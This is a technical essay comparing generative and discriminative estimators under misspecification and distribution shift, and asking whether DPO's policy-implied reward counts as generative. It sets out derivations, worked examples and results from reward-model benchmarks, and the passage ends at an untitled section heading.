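White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that maximum likelihood still converges to a well-defined limit when no member of the model class is true, but the limit may not give the right values for the parameters of interest. For a conditional model, the limit is the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the training inputs, so it usually moves when the distribution of those inputs changes.

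*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to the curve $y=x^2$. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17. For inputs between 2 and 3, the best slope is 5. The first line predicts 2.8 at $x=3$, where the right answer is 9, and there would have been little sign of this problem in its training data. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that a model looks better specified over a narrow range of inputs. Its sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a model as misspecified when its best-fitting parameters depend on where the inputs fall.

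Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each training example's log-likelihood by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that the model fits best where the test inputs are. This can't fix the first line, because no training input lies between 2 and 3. If the model is correct, the weighting also wastes data.

A generative estimator also models the inputs, so it can go wrong in one more place. Vuong emphasizes in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that conditional estimates are robust to a wrong model of the inputs. Naive Bayes lacks this protection. In the spam example, the words and the sender point to opposite labels in 26% of emails, and naive Bayes misclassifies 69% of these, compared with 31% for logistic regression. If such emails grew to half of all mail, naive Bayes's overall error would rise from 20% to 36%, and logistic regression's from 10% to 17%.

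### How modelling the inputs can help or hurt

The main argument for generative classifiers under shift is that they rely less on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, simulate a shortcut. The label is +1 or −1. A core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples and the opposite sign in the other 10%, called the minority. Another 1,024 features are pure noise. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, essentially the method Efron studied, and the discriminative one is logistic regression without regularization.

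At $\sigma=0.15$ the core feature is enough to classify almost every example. Discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut even with only 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands. With so many features, many linear rules separate a small training set perfectly, and gradient descent leads logistic regression to the one with the widest margin. The shortcut and the noise both help to widen that margin. Discriminant analysis instead gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class.

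At $\sigma=0.6$ the order reversed, and discriminant analysis did worse on ordinary and minority examples alike. A calculation with unlimited data and no noise features shows one reason:

| | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of core feature | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Weight of shortcut (coded as ±1) | 4.44 | 2.20 |
| Error where the shortcut is right | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Error where the shortcut is wrong | 37% | 16% |
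| Error over all examples | 3.8% | 2.5% |

A cue that is right nine times out of ten should get a weight of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. Discriminant analysis gives it twice that weight because it treats the two-valued cue as normally distributed. So modelling the inputs helped when data were scarce and the core feature was consistent, but hurt when that model exaggerated the evidence from the shortcut.

Even logistic regression does badly on the minority here, although a classifier using only the core feature would err just 5% of the time. The theory of covariate shift doesn't guarantee good performance in this case, because it assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. At $\sigma=0.6$ the shortcut carries information about the label, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes if the shortcut stops being informative.

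Li and colleagues also varied the sizes of the shortcut and the noise, using 32 training examples. Logistic regression did better on both the ordinary test set and the minority when there was little noise, and discriminant analysis did better on both when there was a lot. For some settings in between, logistic regression did better on the ordinary test set and discriminant analysis did better on the minority.

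### Neural text classifiers

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) was an early neural comparison. It used LSTMs, which are networks that read text one word at a time. The discriminative version averages the network's hidden states and classifies the average. The generative version predicts each word from the label and the earlier words, then picks the label that makes the document most probable. On the full training sets, the discriminative version was more accurate on all six datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on news topics and about 7 on five-star reviews. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative version usually won, which fits Ng and Jordan's two regimes.

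Yogatama and colleagues then tested how the models handled new classes, which they called shifts in the data distribution. In one experiment the models saw one class at a time and could not return to earlier ones. The generative models reached about 90% accuracy on the four news topics and 95% on a set with 14 classes, against 40.5% and 8.3% for the discriminative model, which learned to give the newest label to everything. In another experiment they withheld one class and supplied only a word embedding of its name. The discriminative model never predicted the hidden class. The generative model rarely did at first, but after training on its own predictions it recognized 83% of the sports articles when sports was the hidden topic.

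These gaps are very large, but the first is mostly due to how the experiment was set up. One generative version trained a separate network for each class, so a new class could not overwrite an old one. The other learned its shared parts beforehand from the unlabelled documents of every class. Neither experiment shows how well a classifier handles unfamiliar text from familiar classes.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets, at three model sizes and seven training-set sizes, for 2,835 runs. The discriminative classifier was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and has a classification layer on top. Two others were autoregressive language models, which predict text token by token. The label-first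 version puts the label before the text and compares how probable the text is under each label, so it is generative in the classical sense. The label-last version reads the text and then predicts the label, but it also learns to predict the text during training. The remaining two were a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out tokens, and a diffusion model, which learns to restore text from heavier masking.

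The two regimes depended on model size. With one layer, only the encoder made good use of more data, and the generative models were never best. With six layers, diffusion was best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on large ones. With twelve layers, diffusion and the label-first model beat the encoder on small training sets, but the masked language model was best on the full data.

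The study corrupted the test texts by deleting tokens or replacing them with random ones. This is a crude covariate shift if we assume that the labels stay correct. The study did not test natural distribution shifts. The table gives the share of corrupted tokens at which the twelve-layer models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, had dropped by 10%.

| Classifier | Deleted tokens | Replaced tokens |
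|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model tolerated the most noise, probably because it is trained to restore corrupted text. The label-first model's accuracy dropped at lower noise levels than the encoder's, for both kinds of noise and also with six layers. Being generative was therefore not enough to make a classifier robust to odd wording.

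### Shortcuts in real data

The strongest evidence for generative classifiers is Li and colleagues' main experiment, on five standard benchmarks for distribution shift. They trained diffusion models for the four image datasets and a label-first language model for CivilComments, a text dataset for detecting toxic comments. They chose settings by accuracy on data from the training distribution, without using information about the shift. The table compares these models with ordinary discriminative training. Each cell gives accuracy on the training distribution, then accuracy under shift. For every dataset except Camelyon, accuracy under shift means accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men in CelebA.

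| Dataset and task | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, misleading backgrounds) | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair, correlated with gender) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxicity, mentions of identity) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

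The generative models did better under shift on all five datasets, but their lead shrinks to 0.5 points on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments when they are compared with a discriminative method that rebalances the classes.

Li and colleagues attribute the generative classifier's advantage to its training signal. A discriminative classifier can use the shortcut to get most examples right with high confidence. The loss on those examples then falls to almost nothing, and so does the gradient that would have taught the classifier the core feature. The classifier can memorize the minority of examples that remain. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, and it can always make a text more probable, so the majority examples keep supplying gradient. In CivilComments, the discriminative model's gradient on majority examples soon vanished, while the generative model's gradient stayed similar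 in both groups and even grew slightly.

They also tested whether learning to predict text simply produces better features. Using one architecture, they compared training on the label alone, label-last training and label-first training. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7%, 35.4% and 61.4%, respectively. Label-last training also learns $p(x)$ but did no better than training on the label alone, so the benefit seems to require scoring the text given the label. However, the encoder in the main comparison reached 53.3% with no generative training, so much of the 26-point gap reflects how poorly this architecture did as a discriminative classifier.

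Another weakness of the text result is that the generative model lost 11 points of ordinary accuracy on CivilComments. Most comments there are harmless, so a classifier that calls more of them toxic will lose overall accuracy but catch more of the toxic comments in badly served groups. Some of the gain may come from that trade-off rather than from being better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

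Newer work on images partly confirms the advantage. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) built a generative classifier that predicts an image piece by piece and averages its scores over many random orders. Its larger version scored slightly lower than DINOv2, a strong discriminative baseline, on ordinary photographs (81.3% against 82.7%), but much higher on sketches (45.9% against 35.4%). It scored much lower on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (23.3% against 34.5%).

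Averaging predictions over 20 random orders, rather than using one, raised a smaller model's accuracy on artistic renditions from 35.1% to 46.9%. Sudakov and colleagues observe that predictions from a single order rely more on partial cues. Language models normally read in one order, left to right, so they may share that limitation, though averaging over 20 passes would probably help almost any classifier somewhat.

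### Results in which generative classifiers do worse

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) dispute the whole claim as it applies to text. They object that discriminant analysis has a closed-form solution that suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression requires an iterative search. To remove this difference, they used gradient descent to train two small neural networks on similar simulated data, with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. They compared a 17,410-parameter network that predicted the label with an 18,440-parameter network that modelled the features given the label.

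The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of data tested. The generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance as noise features were added, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. Of two small transformers, the discriminative one also did better.

They then had a language model rewrite film reviews. In the training set, most positive reviews were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in mock Shakespearean English, while in the test set the styles were assigned at random. With a 90% correlation between style and sentiment in training, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative encoder, and near zero for a label-first GPT-2. Both had learned the style far more than the sentiment. Because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, these results are weaker evidence about the effect of the objective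 than the small-network results.

They start from the same fact as Li and colleagues but reach the opposite conclusion. A generative classifier has to model everything that goes along with the label, including the shortcut. It therefore gives a positive review in Shakespearean English a low probability under the positive label, however warm the content. A discriminative classifier can ignore the style.

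Both mechanisms are plausible, and they can operate together. The first concerns whether the classifier learns the core feature at all, and the second how much weight the shortcut gets in the final score. In the simulations, generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones when their model of the inputs was simple and nearly right, and worse when a network had to learn that model from data. This fits the classical theory, in which a generative estimator's advantage depends on a roughly correct model.

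The conflict over CivilComments is harder to resolve. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found that label-first GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every size, and the smallest model had a worst-group accuracy of zero. The label-last versions did much better, with worst-group accuracies of 53% and 54% for the medium and large models. Li and colleagues had earlier found label-first far ahead of label-last. The two studies used different architectures and training procedures, and the later one reports a single random seed for its text experiments. I would not put much weight on either ranking until someone runs both setups side by side.

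Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, describe generative classifiers as "not inherently immune to shortcut learning", which seems fair. They also found that, even without a shift in the data, running the same trained models at lower numerical precision changed about 1% of a label-first GPT-2's predicted labels and none of BERT's.

### The prediction for rewards

If policy-implied rewards count as generative and explicit rewards as discriminative, Li and colleagues' results would suggest that the policy-implied reward is more robust to shortcuts. For instance, if the chosen responses in the training pairs are usually longer, both rewards may end up scoring longer responses higher. On test pairs where the better response is shorter, the policy-implied reward should lose less ranking accuracy than the explicit reward. This could happen even if the explicit reward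 does better in distribution, as the discriminative classifier did on CivilComments.

This prediction is tentative for text because it rests on one dataset and later experiments point the other way. It also covers only misleading cues. For responses reworded without a change in meaning, the closest evidence is the noise test, in which the label-first language model was less robust than the encoder. Li and colleagues' explanation also requires a training objective that still provides gradient after the model gets the easy examples right, so the prediction applies to DPO only if DPO's loss does the same.

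## Is a policy-implied reward a generative estimator?

Whether the policy-implied reward counts as a generative estimator depends on what "generative" means, and people who work on reward models use the word in three ways.

For Ng and Jordan, an estimator is generative if training fits the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In everyday machine learning, a model is generative if one can sample from it, which is true of any policy. In papers on reward models, a "generative reward model" is usually a judge model, which gives its verdict in words. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this last sense and classifies both explicit rewards and DPO's implied rewards as "discriminative", because both produce only a number.

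A model can be generative in one of these senses but not in another. A judge model trained to write "yes" or "no" after reading a response learns the probability of a label given an input, so it is discriminative in the statistical sense even though its output is text. The classical theorems depend only on the statistical sense, so for them, whether a policy-implied reward is generative depends on what its training objective fits.

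### Training objective and form of score

A preference example has a prompt $x$, two responses $a$ and $b$ in random order, and a label $z$ that records which one the rater preferred. Given the prompt, its joint probability splits into two factors:

$$p(a,b,z\mid x)=p(a,b\mid x)\;p(z\mid x,a,b)$$

A generative estimator maximizes the whole product, so it has to model which responses appear as well as which one the rater chooses. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the factor for the rater's choice. Explicit reward models and DPO both minimize that loss, so both are discriminative.

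DPO's loss is not a model of text, even though it contains the probabilities of whole responses, as the Canberra example shows. Suppose the trained policy gave both answers half the probability it does now, 0.09 for "It's Canberra" and 0.18 for "It's Sydney", and moved the rest to other responses. Both implied rewards would fall by $0.5\ln 2$, or 0.35. Their difference would still be 0.69, so DPO's loss on the pair would not change. A joint likelihood would fall by a factor of two for each response.

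The objective and the form of the score are therefore separate choices, and they combine in four ways:

| | Score from sequence probabilities | Score from a scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint likelihood** | Log ratio of a language model fitted to chosen responses and one fitted to rejected responses | Discriminant analysis on frozen hidden representations |
| **Conditional likelihood** | Policy-implied reward trained with DPO | Explicit reward model |

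In each of Ng and Jordan's generative-discriminative pairs, the two models have the same form but different objectives. The explicit reward models and policy-implied rewards that alignment researchers compare are not such a pair, because they share an objective and differ in form.

For the less familiar top right cell, suppose the hidden representations $h$ of chosen and rejected responses follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The log ratio of the two densities is then linear in $h$, with weights $u=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$. This has the same form as the explicit reward, but the weights come from estimating the means and covariance rather than from predicting labels. It works only if the network is frozen, because training could otherwise raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking all the representations towards a single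 point.

### The generative counterpart of DPO

The top left cell is DPO's real generative counterpart. The derivation and examples below are original rather than taken from a paper.

Fit one language model, $p_+(y\mid x)$, to the chosen responses and another, $p_-(y\mid x)$, to the rejected ones. Assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen and the rejected response are independent draws from these two distributions, and that the preferred response is equally likely to come first or second. If the rater preferred $a$, the pair has probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, leaving out the prompt. If the rater preferred $b$, it has probability $p_-(a)\,p_+(b)$. Bayes' rule then gives

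$$p(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)+p_-(a)\,p_+(b)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}-\ln\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward $r(x,y)=\ln\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$. The policy-implied reward has almost the same form, with the trained policy in place of $p_+$, the reference model in place of $p_-$, and a factor of $\beta$ in front. If we keep the formula but train $p_+$ to predict the labels, with $p_-$ frozen at the reference model, we get DPO with $\beta=1$. DPO relates to this log ratio roughly as logistic regression relates to naive Bayes.

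The independence assumption can hold. Suppose someone builds a dataset by pairing each answer from a strong model with an independently sampled answer from a weak one, and always marks the strong model's answer as chosen. The two distributions are then real, the log ratio is the best possible classifier, and the generative fit should need fewer pairs. (What it learns is which model wrote the answer, which may or may not be what anyone wanted.)

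It fails when raters compare responses from a common pool and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen response is mediocre, the rejected one was probably worse, so the two are dependent. To see this formally, draw both responses independently from a distribution $q$. The probability that response $i$ is chosen over response $j$ is

$$2\,q_i\,q_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Independence requires the probabilities of $(i,i)$ and $(j,j)$ to have the same product as those of $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. After cancelling common factors, this condition becomes $\tfrac14=s(1-s)$, where $s=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. This holds only if $s=\tfrac12$. So the independence assumption can be exactly right only if all responses are equally good, which would leave no preferences to learn.

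A small example shows the size of the error. Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt, and let raters see the pairs AB, BC and AC equally often. A beats B in 2/3 of comparisons, B beats C in 2/3, and A beats C in 4/5. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the reward falling by $\ln2$ from A to B and again from B to C. A's share of the chosen responses is $\tfrac13\big(\tfrac23+\tfrac45\big)=\tfrac{22}{45}$, and the other shares follow in the same way.

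| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen responses | 22/45 | 15/45 | 8/45 |
| Share of rejected responses | 8/45 | 15/45 | 22/45 |
| Log ratio of the two shares | 1.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| True reward, with B at 0 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The log ratio estimates the gap between neighbours as 1.01, but the true gap is 0.69. It therefore predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, when the true rate is 80%. More data would not help, since these shares are already exact. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on the same comparisons recovers the true gap.

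The overestimate is a form of double counting, as in the naive Bayes example with "winner" and "prize". With only two responses, every comparison that A wins is one that B loses. The log ratio counts this result twice, as evidence for A and as evidence against B, so the estimated gap is exactly twice the true one.

Larger pools can produce the opposite error. When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log ratio equals the log odds of a response's average win rate, and averaging over very different opponents shrinks the differences between responses. Suppose half the responses in a large pool are good, with reward 2, half are bad, with reward −2, and pairs are drawn at random. A good response wins 50% of its comparisons with other good ones and 98% of those with bad ones, or 74% on average. The estimated gap between good and bad responses is then 2.1, while the true gap is 4.

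None of these errors changes the ranking, because all the responses in each example face similar opponents. When some responses face weaker opponents than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose A beats B in 2/3 of their comparisons and is never compared with C, while B beats C 95% of the time and is compared with C twice as often as with A. B's average win rate is then 74% and A's is 67%, so the log ratio ranks B first. The conditional fit correctly ranks A first because it accounts for which responses were compared with each other.

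### DPO as density-ratio estimation

DPO can also be read as density-ratio estimation, which could seem to make it generative again. Density-ratio estimation is the standard statistical problem of using samples from two distributions to estimate the ratio of their densities at each point. One method is to estimate each density and divide, as with the two language models. Another is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart and calculate the ratio from its odds, which doesn't require learning either density.

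Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that DPO takes the classifier route. The ratio in the data is the odds that a rater would reverse the recorded preference, and the model's version of it comes from the policy and the reference model:

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{p(y^-\succ y^+\mid x)}{p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)},\qquad R_\theta=\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}$$

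$R_\theta$ is $e$ raised to the negative of the difference in implied reward, so DPO's loss on a pair is $\ln(1+R_\theta)$, the logistic regression loss. We can think of one distribution as the pairs in their recorded order and the other as the same pairs with the order swapped. How often a pair occurs affects both distributions equally, so it cancels in their ratio. In the three-response example, A comes first twice as often as B in the AB pairs, so the ratio is 1/2, which gives the correct gap of $\ln 2$.

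Logistic regression is one of many ways to match the ratios. Kim and colleagues derive a family of losses from Bregman divergences, which measure the distance between two quantities using a chosen convex function. If the policy is flexible enough, every loss in the family has the same minimum as DPO. The losses differ in how they weight each pair. One of them, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to safety. Subtracting a penalty from the reward of unsafe responses multiplies the model's ratio by one extra factor, and choosing the logistic loss then gives SafeDPO, an existing method.

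This is useful for designing losses, but it doesn't distinguish policy-implied rewards from explicit ones. If we replace $R_\theta$ with $e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}$, where $r$ is an explicit reward, the same argument describes explicit reward modelling as density-ratio estimation by logistic regression.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate a different ratio, $p_-(y\mid x)/p_+(y\mid x)$, which is the inverse of the one in the two-model construction. They also avoid fitting two densities, instead using a logistic loss to distinguish individual chosen responses from individual rejected ones. Their method needs neither paired responses nor the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it assumes that the reference model is a fixed mixture of the two distributions, $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p_++(1-t)\,p_-$, with the same $t$ for every prompt. Under this assumption, they prove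 that the trained policy converges to $p_+$ whatever the structure of people's preferences.

That guarantee concerns $p_+$, which is a different target from DPO's. In the three-response example with a uniform reference model, the mixture assumption holds with $t=\tfrac12$. The method would converge to a policy that produces A, B and C 49%, 33% and 18% of the time, while DPO with $\beta=1$ would give 57%, 29% and 14%. The implied reward computed from the first policy puts A 0.38 above B and B 0.63 above C, although the true gaps are equal. An implied reward can therefore be distorted even when the policy converges exactly to its target distribution.

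The ratio is also hard to estimate. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out that it diverges where one distribution has probability and the other has none, which is likely for chosen and rejected text. Higuchi and Suzuki applied an extra transformation to their loss because the gradient jumped suddenly during training, but Takahashi and colleagues note that the consistency proof doesn't cover the transformed loss. Takahashi and colleagues instead use the ratio of $p_+$ to the mixture $\alpha p_++(1-\alpha)p_-$, which can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Their training stops raising a chosen response's probability once it reaches $1/\alpha$ times the reference model's. Fitting two separate language models and dividing their probabilities should cause the same instability, because small errors on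 each token add up over a long response.

### Discriminative training of a generative model

Fitting a generative model's formula to the labels alone has a long history in speech recognition and computer vision, where it goes by the name "discriminative training". Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, argued that the name is misleading. A probabilistic model has only one likelihood, so if the objective changes, the model must have changed too. The new model has two sets of parameters where the old one had one:

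$$q(x,c\mid\theta,\theta')=p(c\mid x,\theta)\;p(x\mid\theta')$$

Here $c$ is the class label and $x$ is the input. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent, maximizing the joint likelihood of $q$ gives the same $\theta$ as discriminative training. If they must be equal, $q$ is the original generative model.

Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, blended the two approaches by letting $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ but penalizing the distance between them. When labels were scarce, a blend between the two extremes performed best. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*, illustrate why with two horizontally stretched classes. Each class had 200 training points, only two of them labelled, and the model was built on the wrong assumption that the classes were round. The purely generative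 fit used all 400 points, but this assumption led it to put the boundary at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative fit used only the four labelled points, and intermediate settings did better than either extreme.

They conclude that discriminative training can help only if the generative model is wrong, as in Liang and Jordan's analysis, and that unlabelled data play no part in the discriminative objective. Both conclusions carry over to rewards. For preferences, unlabelled data would be responses that nobody has compared, and adding them would not change the Bradley–Terry loss of either reward.

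Unlabelled text does enter both rewards earlier, because both start from a language model that learned to predict it. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, studied a classical version of this arrangement, fitting most of a classifier's parameters generatively and the few others discriminatively. An explicit reward model with a frozen network and a trainable vector $u$ is close to this design. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, and the discriminative objective can then overwrite what the network learned from the generative one.

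Both rewards inherit this starting point, but slightly differently. The policy-implied reward begins at zero for every response, since the policy equals the reference model, and the pretrained unembedding matrix $U$ determines how the reward can change from there. The explicit reward begins with a new vector $u$ that no generative training has shaped. The two rewards therefore retain different amounts of the generative fit, but this does not make DPO's objective generative.

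A reward model can also benefit from more training on unlabelled data before it is trained on labelled preferences, as in *GRAM* (2025). With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, GRAM's average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 11.0 points higher than that of a standard discriminative reward model and 5.1 points higher than that of a standard generative one.

### Rewards from next-token training alone

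One can also skip the preference data and read a reward from a model trained only to predict text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call this the endogenous reward. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour on the assumption that the expert was pursuing it. With a suitable formulation, the scores a language model computes before the softmax already solve this problem for its training text. For a complete response the reward is

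$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\ln\hat\pi(y\mid x)+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

where $\alpha>0$ is a scale. Within a prompt, then, the better response is simply the more probable one.

The endogenous reward comes from generative training, but it does not belong in the top left cell. It has a model of text but no model of rejected text, so Bayes' rule can't be used to compare the two. The theory instead assumes that whoever wrote the training text was close to optimal under the true reward. This may be roughly right for carefully written demonstrations, but for web text it would count common mistakes as good answers. In the Canberra example, the reference model gives "It's Sydney" eight times the probability of "It's Canberra", so its endogenous reward is higher for the wrong answer. DPO's log ratio avoids this because it divides by the reference model's probability.

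Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that if no token's log probability differs from the expert's by more than $\varepsilon$, the predicted chance that one response beats another is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$ for responses of $H$ tokens. With $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 50 percentage points at 100 tokens, and beyond 200 tokens it exceeds 100 points, the largest error possible.

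The measured results are better than one would expect from this. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark. The endogenous reward and the judge both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge uses the best of three prompting methods.

| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
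| Skywork-Reward 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B, trained with DPO | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 63.8 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any preference training, which is striking. But its 0.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward means little, because it comes entirely from chat and Skywork-Reward is ahead in the other three domains. The totals also may not be comparable, since the endogenous reward's four domain scores average 71.5 rather than its reported total, while the trained models' scores do average to theirs. The models also differ in size, data and starting point, so the DPO model's low score is weak evidence about policy-implied rewards in general.

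The tested reward also differs from the one in the theorem. Li, Xu and colleagues weight each token's reward by a factor that shrinks by 0.93 per token, down to a floor of 0.03. The weight falls below a half by the eleventh token and reaches the floor at the fiftieth, so the opening words dominate the score. On their other tests they use 0.95 and no floor. With such weights, the score no longer reduces to the log probability of the response. There is a practical reason to use weights like these, since each extra token lowers a plain log probability, which penalizes long answers. Still, the accuracy supports a tuned variant rather than the log probability itself.

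Two other experiments show that the score contains usable information. In the first, the reward adapted to the style the prompt asked for. On pairs that favoured an academic style, accuracy was 77% when the prompt asked for that style and 30% when it asked for an entertainment style. In the second, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

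### What classical theory predicts for each cell

For the left column, the theory predicts that, with enough preference pairs, DPO will do at least as well as the log ratio of two language models at predicting held-out preferences from the same source. The log ratio may do better with few pairs, and may keep its advantage with more pairs if chosen and rejected responses are close to independent. This prediction is exact only if both methods can represent the same rewards, which would require DPO to have a trainable denominator too. For the right column, the prediction is the same, with discriminant analysis on frozen representations in place of the log ratio and an explicit reward model with the same network frozen in place of DPO. The nearest evidence is Zheng and colleagues' mixed results on frozen image features.

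To test Ng and Jordan's theory on rewards, one should therefore compare within a column. The endogenous reward has no discriminative counterpart trained on the same labels, so the theorems imply nothing about it except that a generative fit depends on its assumptions.

The theorems don't predict a winner in the bottom row, which compares DPO with an explicit reward model. Both rewards are trained to minimize the same loss. With unlimited data, whichever one can represent a function closer to the true reward will have the lower loss, and classifying one as generative doesn't tell us which that is. With limited data, the result depends on how each reward shares its parameters between responses. The theory of covariate shift doesn't settle the comparison either, because its prediction depends on which reward is correctly specified.

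The prediction that policy-implied rewards resist shortcuts also loses its basis. Li, Kumar and Pathak attributed the robustness of generative classifiers to a gradient that persists on easy examples. In the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The weight is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.05 when $m = 3$ and 0.007 when $m = 5$. The weighting is the same for both kinds of reward, so once a shortcut such as length separates most pairs by a wide margin, both DPO and an explicit reward model get almost no further signal from those pairs.

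Other losses in Kim and colleagues' family behave differently. One, based on a ratio-estimation method called KLIEP, never gives a pair a weight below 1, however large the lead, according to the formula Nguyen and colleagues derive for these weights. Training one policy-implied reward with that loss and another with DPO's, on data with a known shortcut, would show whether the persistent gradient is what matters.

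## How do the two rewards compare on unseen data?

Classical theory does not settle which reward will rank new responses better, so experiments are needed. The fairest ones give both rewards the same starting model and the same training pairs. Two such comparisons cover several models and datasets, but their results differ on ordinary held-out pairs and on mathematics and code.

### Transfer between chat datasets

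Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains answers from many language models, labeled by GPT-4. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between answers in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and Arena contains users' votes between two chatbots.

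They tested every reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets: the two remaining training sets and three more, which cover chat, answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows accuracies averaged over the three models.

| Training set | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implied | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implied |
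|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

On in-distribution data, the two rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90% of experiments. The policy-implied reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on those datasets on average, and 7 points less accurate at worst.

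The 90% figure probably counts each run's average over the five shifted datasets, because results on single datasets were more mixed. With Gemma-2B, the policy-implied reward scored higher than the explicit reward on 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and shifted test set, but never by more than 1.3 points, while the explicit reward's largest leads were about 5 points.

Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on a prompt shift and a response shift separately. The explicit reward did better in both cases.

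The gap between the two rewards is consistent but modest. On another dataset, accuracy fell by about 10 points for the explicit reward and about 13 for the policy-implied reward, so the match between training and test data mattered much more than the type of reward.

### New wording, mathematics and code

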